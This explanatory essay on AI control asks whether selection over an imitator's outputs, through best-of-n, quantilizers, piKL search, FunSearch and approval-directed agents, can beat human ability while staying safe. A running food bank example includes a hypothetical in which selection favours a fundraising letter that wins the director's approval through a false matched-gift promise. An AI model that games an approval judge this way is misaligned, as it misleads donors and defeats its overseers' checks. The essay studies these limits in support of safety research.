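The food bank has no formal definition of a good letter, so the director's approval, or a model of it, has to decide which letters to accept. The arithmetic is the same. Suppose one letter in 10,000 is exceptional, meaning it would raise ten times the usual amount, and the judge accepts every exceptional letter but also one in 1,000 ordinary ones. An accepted letter is then exceptional only about 9% of the time. To raise that to 90%, the judge must wrongly accept no more than about one ordinary letter in 90,000. To be 95% confident of that error rate, the staff would have to check about 270,000 ordinary letters without finding a mistake.

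Researchers discovered how often coding tests accept incorrect programs because they could write stricter tests and run them on thousands of programs within hours. Checking a fundraising letter more strictly requires either a more careful reader, who may share the director's mistakes, or several years of donation records. The false-acceptance rate is therefore likely to be higher for approval than for code, and harder to measure.

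But parts of the decision can be checked almost exactly. The food bank could refuse to send any letter that mentions matched gifts unless a signed pledge is on file. This would block the false promise to double every gift, however highly the director rated it and however many letters the system drew. It works only if the check recognises the promise in any wording and someone has thought of that kind of harm beforehand. The director would still have to judge whether a true story puts unfair pressure on an elderly donor, and for such harms the food bank would still have to keep selection mild.

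## Can such a system do better than the people it imitates?

Even a perfect checker can accept only answers that the proposer generates. Suppose the base policy gives the right answer to some question once in 10¹² draws. Best-of-n then needs about 10¹² candidates for a 63% chance of finding it, which would cost a billion dollars at a tenth of a cent per candidate.

We can measure selection in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the number of candidates. Choosing among 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, among a million about 20, and among 10¹² about 40. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per character, so 40 bits would be enough to determine about seven words. The search could instead select for something other than wording, such as an unusually good argument, but only if the base policy would produce it at least once in about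 10¹² tries.

### An optimiser with very little choice

One critic of quantilizers argued more generally that they do about as well as a perfect optimiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits.

In a long numbered list of random draws from the base policy, an action from the top fraction q usually appears within the first few times 1/q entries. An optimiser that can only select an entry by its number therefore needs about log₂(1/q) bits to match the quantilizer. With q = 0.01, that is about 6.6 bits, enough to choose a number from 1 to 100.

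The critic also argued the reverse, for a base policy that draws strategies as if they were random computer code. Such a policy draws a given n-bit strategy about once in 2ⁿ tries. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy, because everything it selects ranks at least as high. The critic concluded that quantilizers were a failure, since MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by limiting its output and wasn't satisfied with the idea.

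That conclusion doesn't hold for a base policy that imitates people. The system still has only 6.6 bits of choice, but a strategy is no longer likely just because it is short. An optimiser that could output any 100 bits might choose a short and very dangerous program, but a quantilizer that imitates the food bank's staff can produce that program at most 1/q times as often as the staff would.

Carey thought imitation alone was theoretically safe even for broad, autonomous tasks, but he was pessimistic about how capable it could become. He thought systems built to imitate human reasoning could basically offer only speed, not better thinking. Speed is still valuable. A model that reproduced a good mathematician's work at 1,000 times the pace would do ten years of it in under four days. But it would also have to learn as much along the way as the mathematician would, which is hard for a model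 trained on finished writing.

### Ways past the average person

A person's best work is much better than their average work, and choosing from many proposals can produce something close to that best every time. If the quality of letters follows a bell curve and the judge always picks the best one, the best of 100 letters is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. WebGPT's narrow win over its human demonstrators probably came partly from this kind of selection.

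Some of the gain from selection makes up for the imitator's own mistakes. Models trained to imitate players of chess, Go and Diplomacy play worse than those players (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). Small errors add up over a long task. A model with a 95% chance of getting each step right has only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. If selection raised the chance per step to 99.9%, the chance of completing all 20 without a mistake would be 98%.

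A model trained on many people's work might also combine skills that no one person has all of. If one letter in 100 tells a moving true story, one in 100 explains the budget clearly, one in 100 is in good Portuguese, and the model varies these features independently, then one letter in a million has all three. Finding it takes about 20 bits of selection. But if a different person writes each kind of letter, an exact imitation of the staff would never combine the features. Combining them is then an imitation error, so the model's useful combinations and its harmful inventions both come from differences between the model and the people it imitates.

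Selecting at each step gives the most selection for a given number of draws. Choosing among 100 options at each of 20 steps takes 2,000 draws and gives 133 bits of selection. A single choice among complete answers would need 10⁴⁰ candidates to match that. However, the judge must be able to score unfinished work, and the upper limit on how likely rare harms can become rises just as quickly.

### Playing Diplomacy against people

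The board game Diplomacy offers some evidence that a system can stay close to human behaviour and still beat most people. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they can hardly win without cooperating. In the version researchers used, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a method called piKL. On each turn it takes up to 30 likely moves for each player from a model that imitates people, where a move means a full set of orders for that player's pieces. Each player in the calculation then maximises

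expected score − λ × (KL divergence from the imitator).

In the limit, piKL chooses a move with probability proportional to the imitator's probability times e^(expected score/λ). Soft best-of-n approaches the same tilted distribution. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves in 226 games as accurately as the imitator, and scored much higher than the imitator when they played each other. This is possible because an imitator blunders more often than people do, so removing its blunders makes it both stronger and more human-like.

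Bakhtin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent called Diplodocus, which played against copies of itself while the calculation kept the players near the human imitator to varying degrees. These games trained one network to propose moves and another to estimate the expected score. In actual games, Diplodocus assumed that the other players would behave roughly like people, but after the opening it chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, in the limit, one extra percentage point of expected score multiplies a move's weight by e¹⁰⁰, compared with about 1.1 at λ = 0.1. The human imitator therefore had little direct influence on the final choice, and mostly affected which moves the agent considered and what it expected from others.

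The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An even share of the score would be 14.3%. The table covers the 43 players who played at least five games and ranks them by Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of opponents.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
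|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (trained closer to the imitator) | 1 | 27% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low (trained with a looser anchor) | 3 | 26% | 50 |
| Agent trained only to beat the imitator | 6 | 23% | 50 |
| Agent trained without human data | 32 | 13% | 50 |

The standard errors are 4 points for both versions of Diplodocus and 6 for the highest-ranked person, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus beats the best players. Three experts also reviewed the agents' games without knowing which agent was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

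Human-like play is an advantage in Diplomacy because the other players are human. The agent that learned without human data developed its own conventions, which were of little use with people. It would not have that handicap in a game with no need for cooperation, such as chess. Diplodocus also isn't an example of selection alone, because its proposer was trained with reinforcement learning. Its judge estimated a score that the rules of the game define exactly, rather than human approval.

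### Showing the winners to the proposer

A system can also get past the ceiling without retraining its proposer, by showing the proposer the best candidates so far. The proposer then starts from those candidates, so an answer that was almost impossible at the beginning can become fairly likely.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, did this with short computer programs. One task was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension without any three lying on a line. The language model wrote a function that ranked the points, and a fixed program added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. An evaluator ran each program and counted the points. The system kept high-scoring programs in separate groups, and each time it prompted the model to improve on a couple of programs from one group. In eight dimensions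 it found a set of 512 points, while the largest that mathematicians had found had 496.

A run took around a million samples. Keeping only the best one would have amounted to 20 bits of selection, but feedback lets the system gain more from each sample. If a program needs ten improvements, and the model suggests each one once in 1,000 tries when shown the previous version, the search takes about 10,000 tries. Writing the finished program from scratch might succeed once in 10³⁰ tries. The search is this much faster only if each improvement raises the score by itself. If two changes help only in combination, the search has to find both at once.

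AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, edits longer programs with stronger Gemini models and needs only thousands of samples. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires. On a collection of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. A version without feedback, where every prompt contained the same starting program, did clearly worse.

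FunSearch is probably the best evidence that something close to an imitator can beat the best human result. Its model had learned mainly by predicting text and code, with no special training on these problems. But the evaluator was exact and took seconds to run. If the food bank kept showing the model its highest-scoring letters, the new letters would get better at pleasing the director, including any that did so with a false promise.

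### Does training add ability or only reliability?

Reinforcement learning is the other way to change the proposer. Developers have a model attempt problems in mathematics and programming. They check the answers automatically and train the model to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. If it only adds reliability, an imitator with a good checker and many attempts could solve every problem the trained model can.

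Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how often models got at least one of k attempts right, before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models solved more once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, with 128 attempts per problem, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version. In one training run, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

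Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to 25 school problems that the original model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On a harder contest, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did expand what it could solve.

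Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain part of the result. A common training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If all of them fail, it has nothing to reinforce. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 0.8% of the time. Over 100 such groups, the chance of at least one success is 55%. Longer training could therefore plausibly teach a model to solve problems that it would not learn to solve in a short run, and Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training did expand what models could solve.

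Their own method has three rounds. In each, they find the problems that the model can't solve in 256 attempts, or can solve only after many. They then give the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems and follow this with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. This improvement doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a stronger teacher can add new ability.

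The two sides disagree less than they appear to when a task has many steps. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 10²⁰ tries. If training on shorter problems raised the rate to 90% per step, the model would solve the long one 12% of the time. We could say that training only made the model more reliable, since it could already get each step right some of the time. But for anyone who needs the full solution, this is a new ability, because sampling the original model would practically never have produced it.

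The experiments from 2025 could hardly detect this, because they used problems that the original models could solve within a few hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues also limited their conclusion to current methods, and suggested that training at a larger scale, or with many rounds of interaction, might change it.

### The mathematics of 2026

Since then, AI systems have solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the central construction was "some alien craziness" rather than either of the two standard ones, and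 she still thought a more natural proof might exist.

Other results look more like new combinations of known ideas. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that six weeks later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the far stronger Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

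Selection among many attempts doesn't seem to explain the October results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI counts about 63% of the 372 results as fully solved, or roughly one in 17 of the problems attempted. If each problem had one attempt, picking out the successes took only about 4 bits of selection. A faithful imitation of a mathematician wouldn't produce full proofs anywhere near that often, since mathematicians had tried many of these problems for years.

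Speed alone doesn't explain the results either. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. A person producing that much text at the speed of speech would need between two weeks and ten months of full-time work. Some mathematicians have spent far longer on one of these problems.

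Most of the ability must therefore come from the proposer, including any search it does while reasoning. A model that tries an idea, finds a flaw and drops it is selecting at every step, but a count of finished attempts leaves out this selection. The Pro setting also runs several lines of work in parallel, so the average computing cost may cover some selection that OpenAI hasn't described.

OpenAI used much more parallel work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company announced a proof that they can. It used 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The agents took about 88 hours, and putting the proof into Lean took another 17, according to OpenAI's account as quoted in Willison's *On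 the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). If every agent had worked alone and one had won, picking the winner would be about 13 bits of selection. Agents that build on each other's work, as in FunSearch, can achieve much more.

OpenAI didn't explain in its October announcement how it trained the model. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post that an earlier result came from a general model the company hadn't fine-tuned for mathematics. But OpenAI also trains its general models with reinforcement learning, so the lack of fine-tuning doesn't show that the model only imitated people. The 2026 results are strong evidence that a trained proposer can do better than people, but they are little evidence of how well selection could do with proposals from a pure imitator. A fair comparison would give the same problems and computing budget to a model that had only learned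 to predict human text.

### Can the judge keep up?

Proof checkers can verify proofs that human judges do not yet understand. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, but it came with a Lean certificate that a program can check.

A system that relies on predicted approval has no such certificate. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses this limit in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, the 2026 essay with the nanotechnology example. A supervisor outside the system can wait and see whether an invention works. An approval-directed system uses a learned imitation of the supervisor to evaluate each idea while the system is still thinking, so it is limited to what the supervisor knows now.

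If the food bank's director can tell only whether an unfamiliar plan is in the better half, selection adds one bit, whether the system draws ten plans or ten million. If the director's opinion is unrelated to quality, selection adds nothing.

Christiano's reply was amplification, which would improve the judge along with the system. AI assistants would help the director assess a complicated plan by explaining it, looking for flaws and splitting the assessment into smaller questions. Each new judge would learn from the assisted director. Moshkovitz did something like this when she asked GPT-6 Astra for the key claims about one part of the proof, which it gathered from across the paper.

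How long this can go on depends on how well hard judgements split into parts that people can check. If an assessment has 1,000 parts and the director gets each one right 99.9% of the time, all of them are right only 37% of the time. Checking the parts against each other would help, unless the assistants learned the same mistake from the same director. Some ideas may also make sense only to someone who has spent years learning the subject, however well an assistant divides them up. Byrnes doesn't think the algorithms Christiano proposed would work very well, though he sees some promise in approval as a guide.

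Byrnes points to human pride as a model. A physicist may be honest partly because someone she admires values honesty, even if that person knows no physics. The imagined approval affects her behavior, but her ideas about physics come from elsewhere. Similarly, a system could use approval to rule out deception and some other test to select good ideas. Byrnes says he has no plan for building it. A reader of the essay also asked how anyone would notice if the imagined approval drifted from what is good, since nothing in the system would correct it.

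The same reader wondered whether people have this problem too, and whether that is why some of the most able people go into mathematics, where checking an idea is easier than having it, instead of philosophy or long-term strategy. The food bank could test an unusual letter by sending it to 500 donors and counting the money. It has no comparable test for a plan for what the charity should become in 20 years, so the director's judgement would still limit how well the system could do there.
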